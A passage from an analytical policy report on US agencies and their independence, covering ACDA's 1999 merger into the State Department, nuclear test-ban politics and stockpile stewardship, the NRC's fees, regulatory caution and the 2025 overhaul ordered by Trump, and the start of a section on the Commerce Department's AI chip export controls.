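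After his re-election in 1972, President Richard Nixon cut ACDA's budget from $10 million to $6.6 million while asking for $4.2 billion more for the military. The agency's money for outside research fell by three-quarters. The White House demanded resignations from much of the senior staff and all 15 members of the advisory committee, and put a career diplomat in charge of the next arms talks. McCloy, who chaired the committee, tried for weeks to see the president without success, according to a newspaper column that Muskie (1973), in *Arms Control*, read into the Senate record. Nixon did all this without changing the agency's statute or duties.

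The agency recovered in the mid-1970s under its director Fred Iklé, whom Jackson had endorsed. Congress still regarded the agency as its own creation, and in 1975 gave it a part in writing statements on how new weapons would affect arms control. But a later president could appoint people who disagreed with its purpose. In the early Reagan years, Krepon writes, ACDA usually sided with the Pentagon officials who were trying to block agreements. Giving officials a stake in an agency therefore may not protect the policy it exists to promote, since its leaders can work against that policy while keeping the offices and salaries.

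### Traded for a treaty

When the Cold War ended, the State Department proposed to absorb ACDA. The Clinton administration reviewed the idea in 1993. The defence secretary's office and the Energy Department wanted to keep the agency independent, the White House, the CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff stayed neutral, and only the State Department wanted a merger. ACDA survived, but the Heritage Foundation's *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* still urged Congress to close it, and put the agency's annual budget at $61.2 million.

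Republicans won the Senate in 1994, and Jesse Helms of North Carolina became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. He wanted to fold ACDA, the foreign aid agency and the US Information Agency into the State Department. John Holum, ACDA's director, held him off in 1995 with help from Clinton and Vice President Al Gore.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which ACDA had helped negotiate, then gave Helms leverage because he could hold it in his committee. The convention bans the production and possession of chemical weapons, and the United States had to ratify it by the spring of 1997 to join as an original member and shape its inspections. In December 1996 the White House told Holum that ACDA's independence had to end.

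Holum asked his closest advisers whether to "negotiate or fight", and all of them chose to negotiate. Nobody in the White House would support them. All four of the agency's assistant directors had left by early 1997, and there was no prospect that Helms would let the Senate confirm replacements. The officials' only leverage was the president's options paper, which would include keeping ACDA independent. They could threaten to fight for that option if the State Department offered poor terms.

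They won written terms that looked favorable. A new under secretary of state would attend every National Security Council meeting on arms control and could send the president memoranda, which the secretary of state had to forward. The administration announced the merger on 18 April 1997. Six days later the Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, with Helms voting against it.

Congress passed the law abolishing ACDA in October 1998, and the agency closed on 1 April 1999. ACDA had been created by statute and was abolished under divided government, two conditions that lowered the risk of closure in Lewis's data. Neither protected it once the president was willing to trade the agency for something he wanted more.

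The staff had less to lose than the theory assumes. About 200 of them moved to the State Department and nobody lost a job, according to Dean Rust, an ACDA official who helped plan the merger, in ADST's collection of diplomats' oral histories, *ACDA USIA Merger into State End of an Era* (2016). They printed T-shirts showing an ocean liner marked ACDA sinking into a sea marked "State Department". A government can weaken resistance to closing an agency by protecting its staff, much as the Trump administration later paid federal workers to resign.

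### What outlived the agency

The day before ACDA closed, Holum listed the agreements it had contributed to (State Department, *Integration of ACDA and Department of State*, 1999). The main ones, together with the ABM Treaty, form a mixed record.

| Agreement | Signed | Main parties | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban | 1963 | More than 100 states | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | About 190 states | In force |
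| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | More than 180 states | In force, without inspections |
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | US, Soviet Union | US withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT I launcher freeze | 1972 | US, Soviet Union | Expired in 1977 |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty | 1987 | US, Soviet Union | US withdrew in 2019 |
| START I, on long-range weapons | 1991 | US, Soviet Union | Expired in 2009 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | More than 190 states | In force, with its own inspectors |
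| Comprehensive test ban | 1996 | 188 signatories | Not in force |

All the two-party agreements have ended, while the multilateral treaties that took effect are still in force. One state's departure ends a two-party treaty but not a larger one. Some of the larger treaties also have staff abroad whom Washington cannot reassign. The 1997 bargain therefore looks better than ACDA's admirers allowed at the time, since Washington gave up a small agency and gained a treaty with an inspectorate in The Hague.

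The agency's functions inside the State Department fared worse. Rust found that regional diplomats listened to him more after the merger, but his range narrowed. He also found that an arms control argument ended if the secretary of state sided with a regional bureau. Under President George W. Bush, the United States left the ABM Treaty and rejected a plan for verifying the biological weapons ban. In 2005 the department merged the arms control and non-proliferation bureaux, which undid much of what Holum's team had negotiated. The department restored a separate arms control bureau in 2010 and closed it in July 2025.

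Graham argues that a neglected ACDA could always recover, as it did under Iklé, whereas a function inside another department is hard to revive. Spurgeon Keeny predicted the decline in *In Memoriam* (1997), published by the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group that favours arms control. Keeny had lost his ACDA post in Nixon's purge, and most published accounts come from people like him. These accounts do not show that an independent agency would have changed Bush's mind. Graham himself says the director's influence always depended on personal relations with the president and the secretary of state.

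### Paying the laboratories to stop testing

Another way to protect a rule is to give the people most likely to oppose it a stake in keeping it. The nuclear weapons laboratories were among the strongest opponents of a complete test ban inside the US government. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California designed the explosive parts of warheads, and Sandia, based in New Mexico, engineered the rest. At the height of the Cold War, the United States set off about one nuclear device a week at the Nevada Test Site. In 1978 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore personally urged President Jimmy Carter not to give up testing, and he never concluded the ban he had sought.

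In 1992 Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium on nuclear testing, which Clinton extended in July 1993. The laboratories now had little demand for their main product. Congress told the Energy Department, which owns them, to preserve their core skills, and an assistant secretary, Victor Reis, gathered two senior people from each laboratory to work out how. *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl 2016) describes the resulting Stockpile Stewardship Program.

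A thermonuclear warhead works in two stages. Conventional explosives crush a plutonium core, called a pit, until a chain reaction begins, and X-rays from the resulting nuclear explosion ignite the larger second stage. Under stewardship, scientists study each step without detonating a warhead. Staff examine warheads from the stockpile for signs of ageing. At Los Alamos, a machine X-rays mock pits, made of a substitute metal, as they implode. In Nevada, scientists detonate explosives around amounts of plutonium too small to sustain a chain reaction. At Livermore, lasers compress tiny capsules of fusion fuel. Computer models combine these results with data from more than a thousand past tests. Each year the three laboratory directors report whether the warheads remain safe and reliable, and whether confirming this requires a nuclear test.

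The plan gave every laboratory a major new project and its own supercomputer. Livermore got the laser (the National Ignition Facility), Los Alamos got the X-ray machine, and Sandia got a microelectronics complex. Reis's team expected the whole programme to cost $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years, about what the testing programme had cost.

Clinton announced on 11 August 1995 that he would seek a treaty banning every nuclear explosion, however small. He later said that assurances from the energy secretary and the laboratory directors had made this decision possible. AIP's *All Three DOE Nuclear Weapons Labs Win Support of President* (1995) reported that, six weeks after the announcement, he promised to keep all three nuclear weapons laboratories and said his administration would not destroy them through "severe budget cuts or senseless closures".

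The laboratories also gained power over the test ban. When Clinton sent the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to the Senate, he attached conditions, including a commitment to maintain the ability to resume testing. Under the last condition, Safeguard F, the president would be prepared to leave the treaty if the secretaries of defence and energy could no longer certify an essential type of warhead. The secretaries would rely on the laboratories' directors for that judgement.

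### What the directors said in return

The directors' support was cautious from the start. In an interview for the Nuclear Museum, Siegfried Hecker, who ran Los Alamos, recalled telling Congress in mid-1995 that testing was the easiest and best way to keep the weapons safe and reliable. But by 1997 he could report that stewardship was working. His scientists had found several faults that would once have led to a nuclear test, and had fixed them well enough to certify the weapons.

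The Senate took up the treaty in October 1999. Robinson (1999), the head of Sandia, gave the Armed Services Committee an unusually frank account of the bargain in *Statement of C. Paul Robinson*. He said the laboratory directors had called stewardship the best way to maintain warheads without testing, but that this was close to a tautology because the government had told them to consider only the case of no testing. He could not guarantee that the programme would succeed, or even that anyone could prove it had. He expected confidence in the weapons to decline eventually.

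Senator Carl Levin, a supporter of the treaty, then pressed each director on whether he would accept stewardship as a substitute for testing. According to the Congressional Record (1999), Robinson said he would. Bruce Tarter of Livermore said yes if he could rely on Safeguard F, but told the senators that the treaty was their job. John Browne of Los Alamos said yes if the government provided "sustained resources" and kept the safeguard. The next day the three issued a joint statement expressing confidence in a "fully supported and sustained" programme.

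Both sides used this testimony. Jeff Sessions, who opposed the treaty, told the Senate that the directors worked for the president and had endorsed the ban only after much pressing. Joe Biden, then a senator, replied that their doubts were mostly about whether they could count on Safeguard F and $45 billion in funding. The Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October, with 51 votes against and 48 of the required 67 in favour. Many opponents still supported the moratorium, according to the US government's International Information Programs, and Senator John Warner, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, saw no urgent technical need to test.

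The money had therefore not secured the treaty. The directors also had reason to worry about the funding they had been promised, because the House had just tried to cut $600 million from the programme, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decline of the Nuclear Stockpile* reported.

### Support, acceptance or larger laboratories

While the treaty was before the Senate, *The Stockpile Stewardship Charade*, in Issues in Science and Technology, called the programme a "political payoff" to end decades of resistance by the laboratories. It argued that old warheads needed only inspection and replacement parts, and that the lasers and supercomputers mainly preserved the ability to design new ones. It estimated that the government could save $2.6 billion of the $4.53 billion requested for 2000. It also said that the programme's constituency grew to include weapons factories in South Carolina, Missouri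 and Tennessee because the laboratories alone did not have enough support in Congress.

The budget for weapons activities, which covers the laboratories, the factories and the test site, has since grown far beyond what alarmed these critics.

| Fiscal year | Weapons activities budget |
|---|---|
| 1995 | $3.2 billion |
| 2000 (request) | $4.5 billion |
| 2010 | $6.4 billion |
| 2016 | $8.8 billion |
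| 2021 | $15.3 billion |
| 2024 | $19.1 billion |

Much of the later budget growth pays for refurbishing warheads, designing new ones and rebuilding factories, including those that make plutonium pits, so the test ban does not account for all of it. But arms control deals helped to raise spending. In 2010 President Barack Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the weapons complex to win the Republican votes he needed for New START, a treaty with Russia that limited long-range nuclear weapons. The three directors wrote to senators that they were very pleased with the plan. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, although Jon Kyl, the senator who had bargained hardest for the money, voted against it. New START expired in February 2026, but the larger budgets continued.

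Some evidence suggests that the money bought real support. The laboratories stopped opposing a ban and have consistently reported each year that they see no need to test. Their work also solved problems that might have given others a reason to test. In 2006 Los Alamos and Livermore estimated that most plutonium pits would last at least 85 years. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility, which the critics doubted would ever work, produced more fusion energy than its lasers delivered. A National Academies committee concluded in 2012 that the United States could maintain its weapons without testing, given enough resources. The committee's conclusion is better evidence than the laboratory directors' assurances, because the directors had a financial interest in giving them.

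But the laboratories never campaigned for the ban, and their position is closer to conditional acceptance than to support. They would also lose little if testing resumed, because the government would still need the weapons maintenance it pays them for, as well as people to run the tests. Stewardship removed the laboratories' reason to fight the moratorium but did not make them a bureaucratic constituency for it.

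The halt to testing also did not end the arms race in design, though many supporters of a ban had hoped it would. Robinson told the Senate that the treaty allowed new warheads and that the United States had already turned an existing bomb into an earth-penetrating weapon without a test.

### The call to resume testing

On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had told the "Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (2025) that the Energy Department, not the Pentagon, runs nuclear tests. It was unclear whether Trump wanted explosions or missile launches, and later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle the question. Within days Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

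Members of Congress from Nevada wrote to the president on 3 November declaring "unequivocal opposition" to explosive testing. Their state has an interest in the existing arrangement. In April 2026 Representative Susie Lee pressed Wright for steadier money for the test site's underground laboratory and other stewardship projects, according to Defense Daily's *Energy Secretary Stresses Importance Of NNSS And Non-Explosive Tests* (2026). Jobs only partly explain the opposition, since Lee also represents people who would live near any new tests.

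Trump's officials gave him no technical reason to test warheads. Admiral Richard Correll, his nominee to command US nuclear forces, told senators in March that the arsenal was safe and reliable and that he saw no need for tests, citing the annual certification (the Navy Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026)). In May Wright also said there was no need, though he and Brandon Williams, who runs the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, acknowledged that the president could choose to test for other reasons. Williams had said in January that it was "certainly not my job to agree" with Trump on the question.

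The United States had still not conducted a nuclear explosion by November 2026. The certification probably mattered, because it left advocates of testing with only political arguments, such as intimidating China. Practical obstacles mattered too. An official quoted by the Exchange Monitor said that a full underground test would take 24 to 36 months to prepare, and a simple one six to ten. The Heritage Foundation has called for cutting the preparation time to six months. Nothing in the record suggests that the laboratories would refuse a clear presidential order to test.

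### Sensors for a treaty not yet in force

The treaty that the Senate rejected has its own staff in Vienna. It can take effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. In 1996 the signatories set up the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) to prepare for the treaty to take effect. The commission has about 300 staff, who normally serve no more than seven years, and an annual budget of about $130 million, less than 1 percent of what the United States spends on its weapons activities.

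The commission has built about 300 of a planned 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. The stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, sound in the air too low for people to hear, and airborne radioactive particles and gases. Computers and analysts in Vienna combine the signals and send the results to member states. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017.

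Governments pay for this partly because they receive raw data and analysis every day, whatever happens to the treaty, and many lack such sensors of their own. Nearly 90 countries host facilities. Since the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, the commission has also sent data to tsunami warning centres, and its air samplers tracked radiation from Fukushima in 2011. A state that falls a year behind on its dues can lose its vote, a stricter rule than the IAEA's.

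American opponents of the treaty have tried to cut its funding while sparing the sensors. In 2001 the Bush administration stopped paying for preparations for on-site inspections but kept paying for the monitoring system. In 2017 Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Joe Wilson proposed cutting off American money for the commission, except for monitoring. The sensors' useful data gives the organisation a constituency among governments that do not want the treaty, but that constituency protects only the sensors.

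The commission cannot order an inspection until the treaty takes effect. This now matters because in 2026 the United States accused China of setting off a nuclear explosion equivalent to 10 tons of TNT in June 2020. The network was designed to detect explosions of about 1,000 tons. Its data on the event are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). A state can also muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. In October, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reported on an American experiment that used ordinary explosives to learn how to detect tests muffled this way.

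Washington's position on the test ban is now inconsistent. In May 2026 it joined Britain and France in proposing talks on better detection, so that the nuclear powers could be held to a ban on explosions of any size. But on 8 October its delegation at the United Nations held a public event to argue that the norm against testing was "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). The speaker was Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control and nonproliferation, whose office has inherited much of ACDA's work.

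## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors in the United States. Unlike the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, it regulates an industry that cannot operate without its approval. It also has most of the features associated with long life in Lewis's data: its own statute, fixed terms for its leaders and a limit on how many of those leaders can belong to one party. Its licence holders pay most of its budget. The NRC has never come close to abolition since it opened in 1975. But people who wanted more reactors came to oppose it, and since 2024 Congress has changed its mission and President Donald Trump has cut its staff and ordered it to rewrite its rules.

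### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors. It required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already made the country's nuclear weapons, both to encourage these companies and to license them. The AEC paid for research and helped fund demonstration plants, while another part of its staff, under the same commissioners, judged whether the plants were safe.

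In 1964 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to update an old estimate of the worst possible reactor accident. The new estimate was as many as 45,000 deaths, and the AEC kept the work from the public until 1973. In 1971 a federal appeals court held that the AEC's approach to environmental reviews made "a mockery" of the law. Around the same time, emergency cooling water failed to reach the core in tests on a small model reactor. At the long public hearings that followed, some of the AEC's own engineers testified that they doubted the cooling standards their managers were defending.

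The oil embargo of October 1973 gave supporters of nuclear power a separate reason to break up the AEC. President Richard Nixon wanted a single agency to develop every source of energy, without responsibility for licensing. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave the AEC's regulatory work to the NRC and its research and weapons work to a new administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) explains that the aim was to separate the promoter of nuclear power from the regulator. The NRC has five commissioners, who serve five-year terms. No more than three may belong to one party, and under the Act the president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

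Most of the NRC's staff came from the AEC and brought its habits with them. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. President Jimmy Carter's commission on the accident, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that the NRC was preoccupied with issuing licences and still had some of the AEC's promotional outlook. It recommended replacing the five commissioners with one administrator whom the president could dismiss. Carter kept the five commissioners but gave their chairman more authority, and the NRC imposed many new requirements on existing and unfinished plants. Like the IAEA after Iraq, the NRC gained power after a failure, and its reputation then depended on there being no second accident.

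### Who pays for a review

Since 1991 federal law has required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to recover most or all of its budget from the firms it regulates. Current law requires it to recover about 100 percent, excluding some activities such as help for state regulators. *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (NRC, 2026) lists a total budget of $971.5 million, of which fees must bring in $818.8 million, or 84 percent. Charges for particular reviews and inspections supply $188.2 million of the fees, and annual fees supply the other $630.6 million. Each of the 95 operating power reactors pays an annual fee of $5.554 million.

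The NRC bills reviews by the hour, and it sets the rate by dividing its costs by the hours its staff spend directly on regulatory work:

$788.9 million ÷ (1,582.1 staff × 1,481 hours) = $337 an hour

About 40 percent of the cost covered by the NRC's standard hourly rate is agency-wide overhead. At that rate, $337 an hour, a review that takes 10,000 hours costs an applicant $3.37 million. Developers of advanced reactors pay only $154 an hour, because Congress removed the overhead from their rate and left taxpayers to cover it. The standard rate was $318 a year earlier. It rose mainly because the NRC expected to have about 121 fewer staff doing direct work, mostly because of resignations, and had to spread its overhead over fewer hours.

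In his May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump complained that the NRC charges by the hour, "with prolonged timelines that maximize fees". Under the fee law, longer reviews are unlikely to raise the NRC's total revenue, at least in the short run. Congress fixes the NRC's budget each year, and annual fees make up whatever the hourly charges do not cover. If reviewers bill more hours, applicants pay more and operating plants pay less, but the NRC gets the same amount. A long queue of work may still help it justify a bigger budget the next year. The hourly charge also means that the applicant, not the NRC, pays for each additional question, and the applicant has no other regulator to go to.

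Fee funding does not guarantee the size of the NRC's budget, but it gives the agency some protection, because cutting a budget that licence holders mostly pay for does little to reduce the deficit. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* reports a proposed 2027 budget of $892.3 million, 8 percent below the 2026 figure.

### No reward for approving a reactor

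An official who approves a reactor that later melts down will have to explain the decision to investigators. The same official faces no inquiry for requesting another year of analysis, even if the utility gives up and burns coal or gas, which also kills people through air pollution. The AEC's commissioners had a reason to want reactors built, but the NRC's commissioners have had none. On this argument, self-interest makes a safety agency too cautious, which is close to the opposite of capture.

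Critics point to how few reactors the United States has built in recent decades. In his order, Trump counted 133 completed reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978. Of those it has authorised since, only two have entered commercial operation, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. A third reactor that opened this century, in Tennessee, received its construction permit in 1973. Critics also point to the time and money it takes to get approval. NuScale, a small-reactor developer, said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour preparing its design for the NRC. It applied at the end of 2016, and the NRC did not certify the design until January 2023. In 2022 the NRC rejected an application from another developer, Oklo, because the application lacked information. Energy Secretary Chris Wright sat on Oklo's board until he took office.

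The NRC has nonetheless approved many applications. Between 2012 and 2018 it issued licences for 14 large reactors, of which power companies finished only the two at Vogtle. It has also renewed the licences of nearly all the existing reactors whose owners applied. In 2001 it let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone a safety inspection, and a few months later workers found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense. The NRC may therefore be cautious mainly about proposed plants. An operating plant has workers, customers and a member of Congress to speak up for it, and it pays the NRC $5.554 million a year, while a proposed plant has only its investors to complain about delay.

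### What else made reactors expensive

The order's comparison of the years before and after 1978 is weak evidence of the NRC's effect, because much else changed. Growth in electricity demand fell sharply after 1973, interest rates rose above 10 percent, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after that year. When interest in new plants revived in the 2000s, cheap shale gas soon undercut them.

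Two studies come closer to separating regulation from other causes. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, broke down American reactor costs in a 2020 paper in *Joule*. More than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as engineering services and the supervision of labour, rather than reactor hardware. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only some of that. Workers on recent projects were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had assumed. Regulation may still have contributed to the soft costs and low productivity, since a rule that changes halfway through construction can require extra engineers, leave crews idle and force work to be redone.

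Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) compared construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose steeply in the United States and more slowly elsewhere, except in South Korea, where they fell. The United States could evidently have built reactors for less. But South Korea differed in more than its regulation. One state-owned utility had the same firms build similar designs repeatedly. The figures also leave out interest, which makes up much of the cost when a project runs late. In 2012 and 2013, South Korean investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of reactor parts, so some of the savings may have come from neglecting safety.

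Vogtle's problems had a mix of causes. The NRC took almost four years to license the two reactors. After the September 2001 attacks, it had also required new designs to withstand the impact of an airliner, so Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, had to redesign the outer building. But construction then ran seven years late, the cost more than doubled to over $30 billion, and Westinghouse went bankrupt during the work. A sister project in South Carolina had the same type of licence, and its owners abandoned it in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. NuScale got its approval, but its first customers cancelled their plant in 2023 when the expected price of its power rose by more than half.

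Camacho quotes Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the industry, calling Trump's overhaul "an experiment" to find out whether regulation is what held nuclear power back. One early result favours Lyman's side. In November 2026 the NRC issued a construction permit for four small reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas, meeting its 18-month schedule, but August (2026) reported in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump* that Dow still had not committed to building them.

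The NRC's defenders also argue that its caution has been worthwhile. ProPublica notes that the country has had no serious nuclear incident since Three Mile Island in 1979, a record many experts credit to strict regulation and an intense safety culture. Some of the credit also belongs to the utilities, which set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the accident because they understood that an accident at one plant would threaten all of them.

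Japan's weaker nuclear regulator sat inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, an arrangement much like the AEC's. A parliamentary inquiry blamed the 2011 Fukushima disaster on collusion between the government, the regulator and the plant's owner. By late 2013 Japan had no reactors running, so the industry lost far more from lax regulation than it could have saved.

### Radiation without a safe threshold

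The critics' most technical complaint concerns low doses of radiation. The NRC uses the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, with no safe level. If 10,000 people each receive 0.1 rem, about a third of the average American's yearly dose from natural sources, the model predicts roughly 0.6 extra cancer deaths. Nobody could detect this increase, since about 2,000 of those people would die of cancer anyway.

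Regulators derived from this model the principle that doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable". A nuclear worker may legally receive 5 rem a year, but a plant whose workers receive 1 rem must still look for reasonable ways to reduce it. The American Nuclear Society, the profession's main body, thinks plants often just minimise doses instead of weighing costs against benefits, according to Zhang's *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (2026). In Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared the principle to a 55-mile-per-hour speed limit with a second rule requiring drivers to go as slowly as they reasonably can.

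In his order, Trump said that the no-threshold model lacked a sound scientific basis and told the NRC to reconsider the model and the principle. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to keep the model, because no alternative had enough scientific support, and to drop the principle. Plants would still have to meet the 5-rem limit, but below it they could refuse further protection that cost too much. The NRC gave $5,200 for each rem avoided per person as an example of a reasonable cutoff, which values avoiding one predicted death at about $9 million. The Union of Concerned Scientists said there was no technical or practical basis for the change.

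The NRC's own estimate suggests that the principle has added little to the cost of nuclear power. The proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, estimates that the industry would save about $9.5 million a year. Even if all of that went to the 95 power reactors, each would save about $100,000, less than 2 percent of its annual fee. The estimate may miss larger savings in the design of new plants, which the NRC did not try to count precisely.

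### Congress changes the mission

By the 2020s, many groups besides the utilities agreed that the regulator's approvals were too slow. Some environmentalists wanted electricity without carbon emissions, and defence-minded politicians wanted a domestic source of energy. Technology investors had put money into reactor start-ups and expected data centres to buy the power.

The result was the ADVANCE Act, which passed the House by 393 votes to 13 and the Senate by 88 to 2. President Joe Biden signed it in July 2024. It cut the hourly rate for advanced reactors and required the NRC to change its mission statement so that its licensing "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The commission's new statement, from January 2025, refers to "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology. Congress had restored a mild version of the duty to promote nuclear energy that it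 took away in 1974. In 1996, by contrast, it had weakened the FAA's duty to promote aviation. The Act kept the NRC's independence and its safety standard, and made it easier for the commission to hire specialists.

These votes are the best evidence that the NRC's caution turned people against it. Later events under Trump are weaker evidence, because he also removed the leaders of agencies that nobody accused of holding back an industry. Still, the NRC's reputation for delay gave him a popular reason to act and left fewer people willing to object.

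### The order of May 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025, aiming to raise the country's nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. The order gave the NRC 18 months to decide on any new reactor and a year to decide on keeping an old one running, with caps on the fees it could charge to enforce these deadlines. The NRC had nine months to propose a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and 18 to finish it. It also had to reorganise, cut staff overall while allowing growth in reactor licensing, and reduce its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts, to the minimum the law allows.

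On 13 June the White House emailed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman, terminating his position. He had spoken publicly about the importance of the agency's independence. His term ran to 2029, according to House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Pallone Blasts Trump for Illegally Firing NRC Commissioner* (2025), and no president had dismissed an NRC commissioner before. The White House said that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction". The next month Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner who had long wanted lighter regulation, announced she would resign. She cited her family, but people who had spoken to Caputo told Camacho that she was protesting or expected to be fired.

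The administration gained this influence without amending the 1974 law. It put Energy Department officials on a committee that steers the rewriting of the rules, and it requires White House approval before the NRC can publish a draft. Seth Cohen, an Energy Department lawyer on the committee, told colleagues to assume that the NRC would "do whatever we tell the NRC to do", according to records that ProPublica reviewed. Nieh told Reuters that "we make and we own our regulatory decisions" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). The decision to keep the no-threshold model somewhat supports his claim, since Trump had dismissed the model as unsound. But staff told ProPublica that they now hesitate to raise concerns the White House would dislike, and outsiders cannot see the concerns that staff don't raise.

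Between January 2025 and February 2026, 443 people left the NRC and 57 joined it. About a third of those who left accepted the government's offer to pay people to resign. Few staff resisted from within the agency. Scott Morris, who retired in May 2025 after 32 years and had voted for Trump twice, is one of the few who have criticised the interference publicly.

The NRC had defenders outside the agency, many of whom work in or for the nuclear industry. The American Nuclear Society (2025) said that removing commissioners arbitrarily would create uncertainty and could delay the industry's expansion. Judi Greenwald, who runs a group that promotes nuclear power and supports many of the new rules, wants the White House to give back some of the NRC's independence. Like the investors in Greasley and Hanretty's account of British regulators, these supporters need a regulator that others trust, because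 the public may not accept reactors approved by a politically controlled agency. They did not get Hanson reinstated. By November 2025, however, the administration was saying that the NRC would have to grow to handle all the applications the administration wanted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulatory agency will expand, not shrink, for nuclear buildout, Trump official says*.

### The rules in late 2026

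The rewriting covers 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents, according to a letter to Nieh that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September. The order's deadline for finishing passed on 23 November 2026 with much of the work undone, and Nieh expects the work to continue well into 2027. Political control caused some of the delay. Commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion energy in May 2025, but it was still in White House review in February 2026.

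The first major change to the reactor rules under the order came in October, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), which reprints the agency's announcement. The largest proposals have moved more slowly. One of them is 553 pages long and would rewrite the rules for siting, licensing, building and running reactors, according to POWER.

| Subject | What changes | Latest step |
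|---|---|---|
| Fees | Caps on what the NRC can charge for a review | In force since August 2026 |
| Reactors tested by the Energy or War Departments | Applicants can reuse the test results | Final rule, October |
| Public hearings | Most cases take about a year, the simplest six months | Final rule, October |
| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Reviews focus on new designs and significant safety issues | Final rule, November |
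| Radiation | Removes "as low as reasonably achievable" | Proposed, July |
| Reactor licensing and oversight | The 553-page overhaul | Proposed, July |

The final rules mostly change procedure. Applicants must still meet the NRC's safety standards, and those who reuse military or Energy Department data must explain how their reactor differs from the one tested. Hearings start while the technical review is still under way, which saves months without removing anyone's right to object. The fee caps may give owners of operating plants their own reason to complain about slow reviews. The law still requires the NRC to recover nearly all its costs, so a review that runs past its cap will presumably push up those plants' annual fees.

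The proposals that could matter more for safety are not final. Staff have also recommended fewer inspections of existing plants, according to E&E News' *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up*, and ProPublica cites a draft that would cut the time spent inspecting emergency preparations by 56 percent. No accident has tested these changes, and accidents are so rare that the first years under the new rules will provide little evidence of whether they are safe enough.

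Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, so from January they will chair the committees that oversee the NRC. They can question its commissioners and try to restrict its spending, and a later commission could restore a rule that this one repeals. Replacing the staff the agency has lost will take longer. The losses are heaviest in the reactor and materials safety teams and among people with ten or more years of experience.

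## The Bureau of Industry and Security and controls on AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the office of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Since 2022 these have included the chips that companies need to train frontier models, so the bureau is the closest thing the federal government has to a regulator of AI hardware. Like the NRC, it has lost many experienced staff since January 2025. But its budget rose by almost a quarter in 2026, and President Trump has asked Congress to nearly double it in 2027. Over the same period he has allowed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to sell China products that the bureau's rules had blocked.

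### How a licence application moves

The Export Administration Act of 1979 lapsed in 1994 and again in 2001, and presidents used emergency powers to keep its export regulations in force. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the regulations a permanent statutory basis. It also gave the bureau's agents wider powers to investigate and required the government to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies", according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025).

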